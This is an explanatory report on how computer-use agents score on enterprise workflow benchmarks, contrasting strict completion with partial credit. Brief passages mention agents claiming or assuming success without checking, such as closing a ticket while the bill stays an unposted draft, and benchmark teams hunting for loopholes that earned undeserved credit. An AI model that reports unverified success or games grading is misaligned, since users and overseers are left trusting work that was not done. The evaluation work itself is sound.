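# Reliability of computer-use agents on enterprise software: what end-to-end failure rates mean for deployment

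## What computer-use agents are and what a business workflow asks of them

A computer-use agent is an AI model in a program that lets it see a computer's screen or a web page and click, type and scroll to carry out a task. Someone writes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "enter the attached invoice in the accounts", and the agent works through the same menus and forms an office worker would use. Businesses mostly want these agents for workflows, which are complete pieces of office work with a defined result, often done across several applications.

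### The agent's loop

The agent works in a loop, and at each step it observes, decides and acts. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-used test of these agents, formalizes this loop. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s<sub>t</sub>*, meaning everything its applications and files currently hold. The model receives an observation *o<sub>t</sub>* and chooses an action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The action changes the state to *s<sub>t+1</sub>*, which yields the next observation. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process. In an office, "partially observable" is the most important part of that name, because the screen shows only a window or two while the state includes every record in every database behind them. The state also includes things like an unsaved draft in another tab or an e-mail that arrived a minute ago.

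A computer-use agent usually works from a screenshot, and its model refers to places on the screen by pixel coordinates. The agent can instead use the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on a page that also serves screen readers for blind users. In *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for its AI model Claude, such a list has lines like *textbox "Search docs"* and *button "Search"*. Each line carries a reference tag, which the model can use to click the element without locating it in an image. A tag still works when the layout shifts, and the list often takes less processing than an image. But the list leaves out whatever a program draws as a picture, including the contents of remote-desktop windows, so the agent has only the screenshot when it works on the older systems that many firms reach through those windows.

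Anthropic's *Computer use tool* gives Claude 17 actions for controlling a whole desktop. Most are mouse and keyboard actions, such as several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing key combinations. Others let the model take a screenshot, zoom in on small text or wait while an application loads. The model only requests an action, such as a left click at a certain point, and a separate program performs it and sends back the result. Developers call this program the harness, as does OpenAI's *Computer use* guide. The harness also feeds the model its observations and manages its memory.

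A step can include more than one action. Claude may request a click, some typing and a new screenshot in one step, in which case the harness should run them in order and stop at the first failure. OpenAI recommends letting its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts, with loops and conditions, to operate the interface. Two agents that each took 100 steps may therefore have done very different amounts of work.

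The model's only memory is its context, which holds the instruction and a record of earlier actions and their results. Screenshots fill this record quickly, since each takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the word fragments that models read and providers bill for. A long run may force the harness to shrink or condense the history. Xie and colleagues gave their 2024 agents only the last three observations and actions. An agent can therefore reach the form it has to fill in after the invoice has dropped out of its record.

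The model can end a run on its own judgement, and nothing in the basic loop checks that judgement against the state of the applications. Anthropic's sample harness stops when Claude replies without requesting another action, which the code treats as "task complete", or when it hits a limit on the number of turns. In *OSWorld* the model issues a special action, DONE, or FAIL if it judges the task impossible. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking them. One of OpenAI's examples adds an outside check. An agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge, and after it stops, ordinary code reads the page and raises an error unless the badge is there.

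### Why work through the screen at all

Programs can communicate more directly through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program publishes for others to call. To create a bill through an accounting system's API, a program sends one message with the supplier, amount and date in named fields. The system returns the new bill's number or an error.

Doing the same thing on the screen takes dozens of small actions, and each one returns less information. After a click, Anthropic's harness only has to return a short text such as "OK", which confirms that the click happened. The agent has to check the screen to find out whether the accounting system accepted the bill.

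A good API is usually the better route where one exists, but often there is none. *Bridging the Gap*, a Microsoft post for developers, describes organisations that still depend on old desktop applications, most of which expose no API. The established remedy is robotic process automation, in which a script replays a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes, but these scripts break easily. When Microsoft made computer-using agents generally available in Copilot Studio, its product for building business agents, in May 2026, it argued that changing interfaces and unexpected updates to vendors' portals make even simple automations expensive to maintain. An agent that reads the screen again at every step has a chance of finding a button that has moved.

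Work that spans vendors is another reason to operate software through the screen. A firm may keep its customer records with one vendor, its accounts with another and its support requests with a third, and also have to use a client's purchasing portal that it doesn't control. Connecting these systems by API takes a separate project for each. The screen is the only interface they all share, and the main argument for the technology in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) is that an agent using the screen, mouse and keyboard can operate any software a person can.

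Many harnesses let the agent run commands or code as well as click, so a published score for "computer use" may include work the agent did outside the graphical interface.

### One bill, three applications

Organisations use enterprise software to keep their records and run their routines. Customer-relationship systems hold information about customers, suppliers and the firm's agreements with them. Accounting systems hold bills and payments, and human-resources systems hold staff, leave and pay records. Ticketing systems turn each request or complaint into a "ticket" that stays open until someone has dealt with it. All of these systems keep permanent data that many people share, and enforce rules about valid entries.

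In an invented example, a colleague opens a ticket on 24 March that reads "Please enter the Halden Paper invoice and close this when it's done". The attached PDF invoice is for €1,840.00 and is dated 20 March. Halden's record in the firm's customer-relationship system shows agreed payment terms of 45 days. An experienced clerk would need a few minutes to enter the invoice and close the ticket.

First the agent has to *find* the facts. Two of them are on the PDF, but the payment terms, which the ticket doesn't mention, are in another application. If the records also list a Halden Print, the agent has to notice that it is a different company.

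Then the agent has to *carry* the facts across to the accounting system, which doesn't contain the 45 days. After the agent closes Halden's record and until it fills in the bill, that number exists only in the agent's context.

Next it has to *enter* them correctly. The new-bill form already contains today's date and the usual 30 days to pay. These values look reasonable but are wrong for this bill, so the agent must change the date to 20 March and the due date to 4 May.

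Last, the agent has to *confirm* that the system posted the bill. Suppose the form also requires a cost centre and the agent left it blank. When the agent clicks "Post", the system keeps the bill as a draft and shows a red message below the visible part of the page. An agent that does not scroll down or open the list of posted bills will close the ticket even though the bill was not posted.

These actions are hard to combine across applications, though none is hard by itself. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be less reliable with niche applications or with several applications at once. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a realistic test, reflects how common it is for work to span applications. It tests agents in 23 real business systems, and 99 of its 106 tasks involve at least two applications. Half involve three, as the Halden bill does.

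### Scoring the result

A test of an agent on the Halden workflow checks whether the applications are in the right state at the end. Each condition they must meet is called a checkpoint. Here are six checkpoints, with the outcomes of three hypothetical runs.

| Checkpoint | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts hold exactly one new bill from Halden Paper | pass | pass | pass |
| The amount is €1,840.00 | pass | pass | pass |
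| The bill's date is 20 March | **fail** (24 March) | pass | pass |
| The due date is 4 May | pass | pass | pass |
| The bill's status is "posted" | pass | **fail** (draft) | pass |
| The ticket is closed and its note gives the bill's number | pass | pass | pass |
| *Partial score* | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| *Complete?* | no | no | yes |

The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed per workflow, which is 89% over the three runs here. Strict completion, also called the end-to-end, binary or resolved score, is the share of workflows in which every checkpoint passes. Here it is one in three.

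Most tests weight the checkpoints. If checkpoint *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a run's partial score is Σ*w<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*. Its strict result is the product of all the *c<sub>i</sub>*, so one failed checkpoint makes it 0. If the amount has a weight of 3 and the other five checkpoints have a weight of 1 each, Run A's partial score rises to 7/8, or 87.5%, while the score of a run with only the amount wrong drops to 5/8, or 62.5%. Both runs still fail under strict completion.

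Shi and colleagues check the applications and finished documents rather than relying on the agent's closing message. They query databases and files where they can, match text where the result is a document, and use a language model to judge open-ended output such as a report. The agents have no direct access to those databases and files and must do everything through the browser.

Strict completion can seem unfair because it scores Run A the same as a run that never opened the accounting system. Test designers therefore report the partial score too, which is more informative for a researcher who wants to see progress. But a business needs to know which of the six points is wrong, and it can't learn that from Run B's 83%. Until someone finds the error, Halden goes unpaid while the ticket is marked closed. If someone has to recheck all six points to find it, the run has saved less time than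 the score suggests.

### From two-minute tasks to whole workflows

Early progress in the field was measured mostly by scores on the original *OSWorld*, which has 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop with software such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the Thunderbird mail program. About 27% of the tasks involve more than one application. The tasks are short; the median one took people 112 seconds. Computer-science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before completed 72.36% of them. The best model in April 2024 completed 12.24%.

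Anthropic released the first product in October 2024 as a public beta. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) called the ability "experimental" and reported 14.9% on *OSWorld*, or 22.0% with more steps allowed. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, a web agent whose underlying model scored 38.1%. Later results come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release of the same test. On Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results, the first entry above the human baseline dates from December 2025. That agent, built by the company Simular, scored 72.6% and made several attempts at each task. By August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% in a single run using only the screen, and Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which could also run code, had scored 90.2%. The human baseline is a beginner's score on the uncorrected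 tasks, so it is a modest bar. Even so, agents went from completing roughly one task in eight to nearly nine in ten in a little over two years.

In the 2024 results, the students did about as well on tasks that crossed applications (73%) as on the rest, but the agents did worse on them. GPT-4, the best agent overall, fell from 12% to 3%. This gap looks more important now than it did then, when all the agents' scores were so low that it was reasonable to expect better models to close it along with the other gaps.

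*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, some 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. Agents needed more than 250 steps for each workflow, compared with about 30 for each original task. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but on these workflows its partial score was 54.8% and its strict completion rate was 20.6%. Both tests use similar buttons and forms, which the agent evidently knows how to use, so the controls probably don't explain why it seldom completes a long workflow without errors.

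## How often agents complete whole workflows

Three tests published between November 2025 and June 2026 measured how often agents complete multi-step computer tasks with every checkpoint correct. The best agent scored 19% on the first, under 4% on the second and 21% on the third, where the highest listed score has since risen to 44%. The tests differ in software, task length and the models evaluated, so the gaps between these scores reflect both progress in the models and differences between the tests.

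### Controls and workflows in late 2025

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tests single controls and whole workflows separately. Each of its 136 simple tasks uses one kind of control, such as a date picker, a list that filters as one types, or a long table in which the agent has to find a row. Most kinds of control come in 20 versions, because the same function looks and behaves differently across applications.

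The other 90 tasks are complex. In 50 of them, the agent copies or processes data, for example by transferring spreadsheet rows to a form or compiling quarterly sales. The remaining 40 take place in imitations of business applications, including Salesforce for customer records, SAP for stock, Workday for staff and Concur for expenses. After each task, a program checks either the application's state or a structured answer the agent submits. Five agents took the test, and so did people who had never used the applications.

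| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| People new to the applications | 97.9% | 61.2% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| UiPath's agent with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 18.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 10.5% |
| UiPath's agent with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 9.5% |

The agents came fairly close to human performance on single controls but fell far behind on the complex tasks, which took people only about two and a half minutes each.

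The human score of 61.2% is a poor estimate of what a firm gets from its own staff, though Cristescu and colleagues call it a realistic ceiling for current AI systems. People lost points because the instructions were intricate and the applications were new to them. Some tasks also required them to type their answers in JSON, a data format in which one misplaced bracket can spoil the whole answer. A clerk who uses SAP every day has none of these problems. Cristescu and colleagues also cite an older test, WorkArena++, which uses the ServiceNow ticketing platform. People succeeded 93.9% of the time on that test after a little training, while GPT-4o completed 42.7% of the single-action tasks and 3% of the tasks that combined several actions.

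All the authors work for UiPath, which sells automation software, and UiPath's own agent ranked first. It uses one model to plan, another to locate things on the screen and further components to review the results. The paper tests GPT-5 only as part of this agent, so the table doesn't show how much of the score comes from UiPath's engineering and how much from OpenAI's model. UiPath has a commercial interest both in its own agent's lead and in the finding that general-purpose agents aren't ready for business. However, it also published an unflattering result, that its own agent failed four in five complex tasks.

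The scores in the table are averages over three screen resolutions, and the agents did much worse at the highest. On an ordinary full-HD screen, UiPath's agent with GPT-5 completed 28.4% of the complex tasks. Apparently 23 of the 90 complex tasks weren't counted, because the percentages at each resolution and the human score of 61.2% match whole numbers of tasks out of 67, not 90.

Cristescu and colleagues attribute the drop to the architecture of current agents, especially how they handle memory and planning, but the inference is weak. They argue that if agents only needed to get better, they would keep roughly the same fraction of human performance on both kinds of task, whereas the fraction fell from 68–87% to 15–32%. The fraction would fall even if agents made ordinary mistakes only a little more often than people do, because small differences in accuracy per action compound when dozens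 of actions all have to be right.

### SaaS-Bench: four workflows in 106

*SaaS-Bench* (May 2026) uses real software instead of imitations. Shi and colleagues installed 23 open-source systems that organisations can run themselves, such as the accounting program BigCapital and the customer-records system Twenty. The systems cover six fields: business operations and finance, healthcare administration, software projects, team documents, small-scale food supply and independent media. The team filled the databases with public data where it existed and with realistic records from a language model where it didn't. Before every run, a script restores all the systems to the same starting state.

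Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the tasks from job roles such as finance operator or healthcare administrator. Human experts then challenged and revised the drafts, and carried out each remaining task themselves. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how often an ordinary office worker would complete them without error. Opus 4.6 took more than 100 steps on 91 of the 106 final tasks.

An agent receives only a browser, the task, the web addresses of the applications and the logins. It can't run scripts on a page. Shi and colleagues tested 14 models from nine developers under these conditions. "High" in a model's name is a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

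| Model | Workflows completed | Strict completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 of 106 | 3.8% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.5 High | 2 of 106 | 1.9% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 106 | 1.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 High | 4 of 106 | 3.8% | 37.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 106 | 0.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 2 of 106 | 1.9% | 29.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 of 106 | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 106 | 0.0% | 27.1% |
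| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 2 of 106 | 1.9% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash High | 1 of 106 | 0.9% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 106 | 0.9% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (text tasks only) | 1 of 74 | 1.4% | 21.5% |
| GLM-5.1 (text tasks only) | 0 of 74 | 0.0% | 17.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (text tasks only) | 0 of 74 | 0.0% | 15.8% |

The strict scores include too few successes to rank the models. A model that completed four of 106 workflows could have a true completion rate between about 1.5% and 9%, and the range for a model that completed two mostly overlaps that. It is much more certain that completion rates are low, because the 14 models together completed only 20 workflows in nearly 1,400 attempts.

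The partial scores distinguish the models better, and they also vary by type of work. In team documents, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 65.2% of the available credit. The best score was 36.4% in business operations and finance and 30.9% in healthcare administration. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to structured records, numerical constraints and field-specific procedures, which also make up most back-office work. Taking more steps didn't by itself raise scores. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 175 steps per task and earned nearly twice the partial score of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which averaged 324.

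The figure of "under 4%" describes the models of spring 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer ones since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the successor to the best Claude model in the table, dates from 28 May 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and Opus 5.5 has come out since. OpenAI has gone from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, whose launch Fortune (2026) covered on 3 September, and then to GPT-6.2 Astra. There are no known results for any of these newer models on the 106 *SaaS-Bench* tasks.

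### OSWorld 2.0 at its launch

The newer models have results on *OSWorld 2.0*, a test of 108 long workflows. The agent works on a full desktop with ordinary programs and 31 websites hosted by the research group XLANG Lab, including an e-mail inbox, a bank and several business portals. The desktop already contains an invented user's files, messages and earlier submissions, which hold much of the information the agent needs.

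In one workflow, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim by following a PDF guide to an old-fashioned claims portal. It has to pick the right amount from cluttered receipts, match the charges to a bank account, and find the employee details in a previous claim. While it is working, a new e-mail changes what it should submit. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user, played by a language model that knows only a few facts about the task.

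Each workflow has 27 checkpoints on average. Programs award most of the points by inspecting the final state, and a language model awards the remaining 12% or so. Before a workflow entered the test, two people independently completed it. The team also searched agents' runs for loopholes that earned undeserved credit and for correct answers that the checks rejected.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score at launch, completing 20.6% of workflows. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, and Qwen 3.7-Plus, the weakest of the seven models, completed 2.8%. Completion rates were much lower for longer workflows. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, but none of the models in that comparison completed any that take a person more than 163 minutes.

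Four models have scores on both this test and *SaaS-Bench*, so comparing them can show how much of the difference in scores comes from the tests rather than the models. The *OSWorld 2.0* columns show each model at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | *SaaS-Bench* strict | *OSWorld 2.0* strict | *SaaS-Bench* partial | *OSWorld 2.0* partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.8% | 18.2% | 43.9% | 48.9% |
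| GPT-5.5 | 1.9% | 13.0% | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 23.3% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.9% | 4.6% | 34.1% | 22.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 3.8% to 18.2% without any change in the model. Comparing the 3.8% from May with the 44% from December therefore wrongly counts that increase as progress.

The published results don't show why the strict scores are so much higher on *OSWorld 2.0*, but two differences probably matter. Only 65% of *OSWorld 2.0* workflows require more than one application or service, compared with 93% on *SaaS-Bench*. Agents on *OSWorld 2.0* can also run commands and edit files directly, and 78% of GPT-5.5's effort went to code, files and APIs. An agent that is only allowed to use a company's accounting system through the browser works in conditions closer to those of *SaaS-Bench*. The subject matter of *OSWorld 2.0* is also further from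 back-office work, since research, education and creative production make up over 40% of its workflows.

### From 20.6% to 44.33%

As of 5 December 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard on the website of Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project. Its strict score is 44.33% and its partial score is 77.67%. The leaderboard also lists Claude Opus 5 at 31.43% with the same maximum reasoning effort and way of issuing actions. It lists the model twice at each of five effort settings, without explanation.

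Steel, a site that tracks benchmark results, attributes the 31.43% to Snorkel's own run and cautions that the test has two releases, from June and August, with different tasks and grading. The two sets of Opus 5 scores may come from different releases, but neither site confirms this. Scores for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also differ. Meta reported 32.0% on the August release, while Snorkel's leaderboard lists 39.25%.

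| Agent | Strict | Partial | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0*, at launch |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34% | 62.72% | Snorkel's run |
| Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | its maker, Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.43% | 68.31% | Snorkel's run |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | its maker, Meta |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25% | 69.56% | Snorkel's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | its maker, Anthropic, with changed tasks and grading |
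| Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel's leaderboard |

Neither Opus 5 figure corresponds to a whole number of workflows out of 108. The figures may be averages over several runs, or some workflows may have been left out of the count. For example, 43 completions out of 97 would give 44.33%, and 33 out of 105 would give 31.43%. If those were the counts, treating the missing workflows as failures would lower the top score to about 40%.

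The cautious reading of the trend relies on the two figures with a known origin. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6%, and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released eight weeks later, scored 31.43%, an improvement of about half in one model generation. On the generous reading, strict completion more than doubled. The difference matters to a buyer because the best listed agent fails more than two-thirds of the workflows on the cautious reading, but only a little over half on the generous one.

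### What the newest models add

Neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, appears on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The model that scored 44.33% dates from July, so the best agents available in December may well do better.

The best available figure for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, is Anthropic's 41.7%. Mengqi Yuan, who presented *OSWorld 2.0* at a Snorkel event a day after Fable 5.1's release, put the model's strict completion rate above 45%. The lower figure is safer to use because Steel takes it from Anthropic's own documentation. Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for that run, so the result doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 is better or worse than Opus 5.

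GPT-6 Astra has no published strict score. OpenAI announced a score of 72.6% on *OSWorld 2.0*, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and said Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. According to Steel, these are partial scores on the subset of workflows that runs offline. OpenAI's figures show speed and partial progress, but not how many workflows Astra finished. Trackers also emphasize different scores. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, charts strict completion, whereas Steel ranks agents by partial score.

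The closest thing to a current result for the newest models comes from Agents' Last Exam, a different test of long professional workflows. Snorkel's site lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on version 1.1. These scores are weak evidence of how well agents operate graphical software, because the test lets them use commands, code and APIs throughout. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that graphical software was the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam. The scores do suggest that the newest models aren't far ahead of the others on long workflows, since Alibaba's Qwen 4 is at 46.7%.

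### The trend by December 2026

Progress has been fast, including among cheaper models. In June MiniMax M3 completed 4.6% of the *OSWorld 2.0* workflows. Its successor, M3.1 Flash, now completes 26.85%, above the top score at the benchmark's launch, which was Claude Opus 4.8's. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) shows similar gains in partial scores for Google's Flash models, the lighter versions of Gemini. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 33.8%, 3.7 Flash 50.6% and 3.8 Flash 59.0%, all by early September. Yutori sells a competing agent, but it compiled these figures from other companies' announcements.

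Earlier results also suggest that agents have improved. *UI-CUBE*'s agents completed at most a fifth of tasks that take people a couple of minutes. A year later, the leading agents complete between a third and nearly half of workflows that take people more than an hour. The software and scoring differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement, but the difference in results would be hard to explain without a large gain in ability. It is also evidence against the view that better training would do little for workflows.

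Still, all the listed strict scores on the long-workflow tests are below 50%. The 44.33% score is based on only 108 workflows, so sampling error alone is about nine percentage points in either direction, and the true rate on similar work could be slightly above half. It is unlikely to be close to the 80% to 90% that agents reach on the original OSWorld's short tasks.

Work that depends on a firm's records and rules may be even harder. Snorkel's site lists tests of "enterprise environments" separately from computer use, and these may not involve a screen. On SnorkelRevOps, which tests sales and revenue operations and requires agents to update business records, the top listed score is 18.4%, by Gemini 4 Argon. On SnorkelFinance 2.0 it is 25.1%, by Grok 4.6. Both models are among the newest, but they score well below the top *OSWorld 2.0* result of 44.33%, so that result may not carry over to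 work on a firm's accounts or customer records.

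## How to read a published score

The scores of under 4% and 44% come from different tests, but both measure the share of workflows finished. Many published figures measure something else, and others measure finished workflows but under conditions very different from those in an office.

### What the number counts

The tracking site Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on *OSWorld 2.0* and Simular's agent Sai at 73.0%. Both figures are partial scores, and the strict scores are 41.7% and 28.25%, respectively.

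Fable 5.1 finished about 42 of every 100 workflows, not the 78 that someone would expect from reading 77.9% as the share of tasks done. Each of the other 58 had at least one failed checkpoint. Sai finished about 28 of every 100.

The two scores together also show how far the agent got on the workflows it didn't finish. A finished workflow earns full credit, so if the partial score is *P* and the strict score is *S*, the unfinished ones earned an average of (*P* − *S*)/(1 − *S*).

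| Agent on *OSWorld 2.0* | Strict | Partial | Average credit on unfinished workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

Fable 5.1 finished 13 more workflows in every hundred than Sai, but their partial scores differ by only five points. Both left their unfinished workflows in about the same condition. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its run.

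Ranking agents by partial score can also mislead a buyer. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% versus 48.9%) but finished fewer of the workflows (13.0% versus 18.2%).

Announcements don't always make the metric obvious. The main text of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the 72.6% without mentioning partial credit, and the words "partial score" appear further down, in the results table. On the older OSWorld-Verified, a score of 83.5% means that the agent completed 83.5% of the tasks, so readers who know that test are especially likely to misread the new figures.

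### Which tasks, and with what tools

GPT-5.5 has strict scores of 1.9% on *SaaS-Bench*, 13.0% on *OSWorld 2.0* and 85.0% on *MyPCBench*. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) simulates the desktop of Michael Scott, the office manager from the sitcom *The Office*. Its 17 web applications imitate services such as Gmail, Slack, Uber and Chase Bank, and contain about 2,400 e-mails and 1,800 bank transactions. The 184 tasks are requests to a personal assistant, such as paying back a colleague or working out what Michael usually tips.

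The 85.0% comes from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the same 184 tasks to study how agents recover from errors. Jang and colleagues had earlier run GPT-5.5 on those tasks, and it completed 29.3%.

| GPT-5.5 on | Strict | Partial | Tools | Checkpoints per task | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SaaS-Bench* | 1.9% | 43.8% | browser only | typically 10–20 | 200 |
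| *OSWorld 2.0* | 13.0% | 49.5% | screen, commands and code | 27 | 95 |
| MyPCBench (Jang and colleagues) | 29.3% | 54.1% | screen and command line | 6.5 | 46 |
| MyPCBench (Hu and colleagues) | 85.0% | – | screen and command line | about 18 (in a sample) | – |

In the first three rows, the partial score rises by only ten points, while the strict score rises fifteenfold. Task length is one likely reason, since GPT-5.5 took about 200 steps on a *SaaS-Bench* task and 46 on a MyPCBench task, though the teams count steps differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable. A task with fewer checkpoints also has fewer ways to fail, but checkpoint count can't be the whole explanation, because *OSWorld 2.0* has the most checkpoints per task and GPT-5.5 still did better there than on *SaaS-Bench*.

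The mix of tasks also matters within a single test. About a third of the MyPCBench tasks involve one application. GPT-5.5 completed one of the 22 tasks that involve seven or more.

The type of software also makes a large difference. *SCUBA* (Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 Salesforce tasks drawn from interviews with users. Agents built on open-source models that did well on the original OSWorld completed under 5% of these tasks, while agents built on closed models completed up to 39%. The models are now old, but the result suggests that a score on a general desktop test is a poor basis for choosing an agent for a customer-records system.

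On MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 completed 23.9% of the tasks using the screen alone and only 29.3% when it could also type commands. Even that improvement depended on a short hint in the prompt to use commands for looking things up and the screen for doing the work. In a preliminary run without the hint, GPT-5.5's partial score was about 24 points lower than with the screen alone, because the model tended to find an answer through the command line and stop. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model, mixed up the formats of the two tools, and its partial score fell from 20.2% to 7.0%.

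GPT-5.5 scored 29.3% in Jang and colleagues' test and 85.0% on the same tasks in Hu and colleagues' later study. Hu and colleagues ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and allowed 200 steps, where Jang and colleagues had allowed 100 turns. The higher limit probably explains little of the difference, since GPT-5.5's completions in the earlier test had levelled off by about step 60. Shorter checklists don't explain it either, since each run in a sample of 245 from the later study had about 18 checkpoints, compared with an average of 6.5 in the earlier test.

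The scoring rules probably explain more. Both teams used a language model as the judge, but Jang and colleagues required the agent to do the work in the applications. In one run, a Claude model read three projects' data through the browser's console, and the judge failed it for never opening the projects on the screen. Hu and colleagues told their judge to accept a result reached by another route, even if the checkpoint names a particular application.

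A rule like that should help GPT-5.5 most, because 52% of its actions in the earlier test went through the command line, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.9% in Hu and colleagues' test, only 13.5 points more than the older Opus 4.6 scored in Jang and colleagues' test, while GPT-5.5 gained almost 56 points between the two. But the harness, the step limit, the checklists and the judge all changed at once, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

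A firm that gives an agent only a login to its accounting system should therefore focus mostly on the 1.9%. The 85.0% comes from a test in which the agent had a command line and did personal errands, and how it completed them did not affect its grade.

### Who ran the test, and with what settings

Claude Opus 5 has at least four partial scores on *OSWorld 2.0* at high or maximum effort. Snorkel's run gave 68.31%. OpenAI's launch table gives 70.2%, which the benchmark's own team measured on the offline subset. Anthropic reported 70.6%, and the top entry on Snorkel's leaderboard is 77.67%. These scores span more than nine points, while GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 2.4 points in OpenAI's table. That lead is meaningful only because both models' scores come from the same subset and release.

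Developers also summarize repeated runs differently. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's 70.6% is an average over five runs, while Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. OpenAI reports its highest score across levels of reasoning effort. A customer normally runs a task once, at a setting chosen partly for its price, so the average is the most useful of these figures.

Reasoning effort alone can change a score substantially. Snorkel's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0* has two sets of strict scores for Opus 5. One rises from 19% at low effort to 31% at maximum, and the other from 22% to 44%. But more effort doesn't always raise the strict score. Claude Sonnet 4.6's partial score rose from 33.9% at medium effort to 41.5% at maximum, while its strict score fell from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of one workflow.

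Changing the step limit can reverse a ranking. Snorkel's site has separate tables, evidently for limits of 500, 300 and 150 steps.

| Step limit | Claude Opus 4.7 strict | GPT-5.5 strict |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 300 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 150 | 4.6% | 13.0% |

A firm that stops long runs to control costs would do much better with GPT-5.5, although Opus 4.7 ranks higher on the main leaderboard. In this comparison, GPT-5.5 could issue several actions per step, while Opus 4.7 could issue only one. When XLANG Lab let Opus 4.7 issue several actions per step, with 500 steps, the model's strict score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%.

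Tracking sites are useful for finding scores, but a buyer should trace each score back to whoever produced it. Steel.dev calculated its 70.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI's remark that the model was 2.1 points behind Astra. Its summary still gives 32.0% as the best strict score, although its first entry, for Fable 5.1, has 41.7%. OpenAI's page gives the release, subset and metric for Astra's 72.6%. All the GPT-5.5 scores above come from research teams, so their conditions are in those teams' papers, not on OpenAI's site. Steel.dev marks the figures for Fable 5.1 and Sai as the developers' own, and Simular is also a co-author of the benchmark.

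### Whether the marking is right

Even a score with well-documented conditions can be wrong if the test marks correct work as a failure. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five established tests had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

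The study found that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the automatic check rejected it. For example, one agent correctly listed five recommended books and was marked as failing. In the other seven (4.7%), the task was broken, as when an agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Another five runs were unclear.

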